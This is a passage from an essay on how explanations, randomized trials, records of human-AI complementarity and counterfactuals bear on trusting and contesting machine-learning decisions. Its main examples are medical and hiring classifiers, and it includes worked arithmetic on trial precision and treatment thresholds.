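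The effect of explanations may also depend on the user. Cau and Spano (2025) found that explanations of single predictions improved accuracy when the model was right. When the model was wrong and had low confidence, the explanations reduced over-reliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it among people who do. One such result is not enough to design a hospital system around, but it is evidence against assuming that thoughtful users won't over-rely on a model.

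The most encouraging evidence comes from explanations people can check against something other than the model. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made claims about a dataset and attached citations to the steps and results behind each claim. With citations, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate than they did with no explanation. Showing the program code instead was less effective for incorrect claims, presumably because the code was harder to follow. The experiments measured how accurate the claims seemed to participants, not what participants would have done with them.

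*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similar contrast. People who said they relied more on the system used its explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26), while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the system less. The correlations don't show the direction of cause. Wary people may look for evidence, or looking at evidence may make people wary.

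On this account, a heat map of an X-ray doesn't help a doctor much, because even after seeing that L used the left lung, she still has to judge whether the lung is diseased. A link to earlier X-rays of the same patient might help her more, and it doesn't have to explain L.

The results of these experiments mostly don't apply to other uses of explanations. An engineer who erases a highlighted marker to test a model has many cases and the time to compare its outputs with correct answers, whereas a doctor on a night shift has to decide about one patient before the correct answer is known.

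*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of whoever or whatever people trust. People can trust someone who isn't trustworthy. One woman practiced psychiatry for over twenty years without any medical qualification, and her patients presumably trusted her because they didn't know. A hospital should probably be alarmed if it surveys its doctors and finds that explanations increased their trust in M, because the survey measures the doctors' attitude, not whether M is trustworthy.

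### What a randomized trial can show

According to Berger and colleagues, these experiments typically consist of one short session of about 30 cases, without practice. A hospital that wants to know whether a classifier helps its patients can instead run a randomized trial, which compares the outcomes of patients whose doctors use the classifier with those of patients who get usual care. Such a trial can test the combined performance of people and model, which Hatherley holds matters most.

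A trial could distinguish M from L even at the first hospital, where their test scores match. M's label mostly reflects who already looked ill. A doctor can see that for herself, so M would probably make little difference to her decisions, but she could learn something new from L.

But the trial tests one version of the model together with certain doctors and their routines. If L's patients do no better than the others, the trial alone can't show whether L was wrong too often or the doctors ignored it. If they do better, the result may not hold after an update, or at a hospital where doctors are busier. Randomization makes the two groups similar to each other, but not necessarily to patients at another hospital.

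Doctors also learn. One who uses L for half her patients may start to read X-rays better for the rest, and the trial will then understate L's benefit. Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole doctors to one group or the other, but this makes the trial less precise, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. Suppose 40 doctors see 100 patients each, and the correlation between results for patients of the same doctor is 0.05. The 4,000 patients then give about as much information as

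4,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 670

patients who each had a different doctor. Trials large enough to detect rare harms are therefore expensive, and the developer may have replaced the model before one ends.

### A record of successful teamwork

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, propose a way to use results about people and models working together. They extend computational reliabilism from algorithms to interactions by treating a person who consults a model under a fixed procedure as a single process. On their account, a patient or regulator is justified in believing the joint output if and only if that process is reliable.

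Their main evidence is complementarity, which a team achieves on a set of cases when

team's error < the smaller of the person's error and the model's error

A record of good decisions made with a model's output is one indicator of reliability, alongside others such as training, monitoring and sound choice of the task. Such a record suggests that using the model this way brings out something neither the person nor the model could supply alone.

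Ferrario and colleagues say that complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If a model never makes a mistake, no team can beat it, so complementarity is impossible, yet a doctor who always defers to it will always be right. Similarly, a doctor who always follows L is right 90% of the time without any complementarity. A doctor who is right 60% of the time and a model that is right 62% of the time achieve complementarity if they reach 65% together, but 65% is still not reliable.

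Berger and colleagues' re-analysis suggests that teams seldom outperform their better member, so few hospitals will have such a record. A hospital that does should also report the size of the gain. If L alone is right about 900 patients and the team is right about 901, the team satisfies the definition, but the difference could easily be luck. Ferrario and colleagues add that a gain may not be worthwhile if it requires constant monitoring or makes decisions take much longer.

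Their proposal raises the generality problem in a new form because it allows different qualified people to carry out the same process. The record might come from experienced radiologists while a junior doctor treats the patient in question, and whether it supports her decisions depends on how narrowly someone defines "qualified". She also can't use a record to decide what to do when she and L disagree about the patient in front of her, because complementarity is measurable only once the correct answers are known. Because of this limit, which Ferrario and colleagues accept, their proposal is more useful to the regulator than to the doctor.

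### From justified belief to justified action

A doctor may have good reason to believe a model's output and still not know what to do. Durán and Jongsma hold that justified belief in a result is necessary but not sufficient for justified action.

In one example, an algorithm detects whether a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. When it does, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups accept the algorithm's result and put safety first.

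A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let p be the probability of infection, H the harm of treating an infection late, and S the harm of giving antibiotics needlessly. If those are the only harms that matter, treating now is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × S, or equivalently p > S / (S + H)

A doctor who thinks late treatment is nine times as bad as needless antibiotics will treat when the risk is above 10%, while one who thinks it is three times as bad will wait until the risk passes 25%. If the algorithm's estimate is 15%, the first will treat and the second will wait, even if both are certain the estimate is correct. Neither better testing nor a better explanation of the algorithm can settle their disagreement.

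Patients' values matter too. An algorithm might rank treatments by how long they extend life, while a patient cares more about avoiding pain. Durán and Jongsma recommend that systems present several suitable treatments and that doctors discuss the risks and side effects with the patient. They attribute the danger of overlooking patients' values to a lack of choice, not to opacity. This seems right, since a fully transparent ranking could also ignore what the patient wants.

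*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* proposes that organizations have widely adopted machine learning models, even though the models seem to offer no reasons for their outputs, because people implicitly accept reliabilism. It adds that reliabilism can leave out the moral justification that some uses also require, and recommends robust human processes as a moral "wrapper" around a model's outputs.

Widespread adoption is weak evidence that people hold any theory of justification. Some buyers want to save money, and others copy their competitors without asking for a track record. But the second part of the argument doesn't depend on the first. A reliable prediction that a defendant will offend again doesn't establish that a court may use it to lengthen his sentence.

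Evidence is also needed that the wrapper itself works. If it consists mainly of a person who reviews each output, the experiments on reliance are discouraging: people in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* overrode only about two in five wrong answers. Such a reviewer may be someone to blame for errors without preventing many of them. Procedures that don't depend on spotting individual errors, such as limits on what officials may use a model for, could be more effective.

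### Explanations and the right to contest a decision

A person who thinks a decision about her was wrong may want an explanation even if the model behind it is reliable. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* defines contestability as providing information that she can use as grounds for demanding that the decision be revoked. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove the decision wrong.

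Challenging a decision is different from justifying the use of a model, which concerns the model's record over everyone it affects. It also differs from recourse, which means helping a person get a better decision next time. A rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got him an interview can plan for his next application. If he learns that he would have got the interview if he were white, he has grounds to challenge the rejection.

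Suppose the first hospital lets M send patients home automatically, and M sends home an ill patient whose image has no marker. She learns from an explanation that M's output would have been "pneumonia" if the image had carried the marker. She can then reasonably demand that a doctor look at her lungs. The explanation doesn't show that M is right about 90% of patients there, but she doesn't need to know that to make her demand. Anyone with access to M can check the explanation by adding a marker to her image and running M again.

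Other cases require more than a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs after an algorithm processed his personality test results. To contest this, he needed to know that better test results would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his results were due to his illness and that the illness had little effect on how well he could do the work, neither of which a statement about the algorithm could establish.

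Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, and an institution can choose to disclose a harmless one. It could tell an applicant about the internship and leave out his race. Disclosing everything relevant quickly becomes impractical, because characteristics can matter in combination. A rule that favors white men might reject a woman who isn't white, and changing only her race or only her sex would make no difference, but changing both would. Ruling out such combinations requires checking 7 changes (2³ − 1) for three yes-or-no characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

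*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* suggests letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. This makes it harder for the institution to choose only counterfactuals that favor it, though an applicant allowed five still has to guess which five matter. The paper assumes for simplicity that no human makes the final decision. When a doctor makes that decision, the patient also needs to know how the doctor used the output, and she can't learn that by running the model again.
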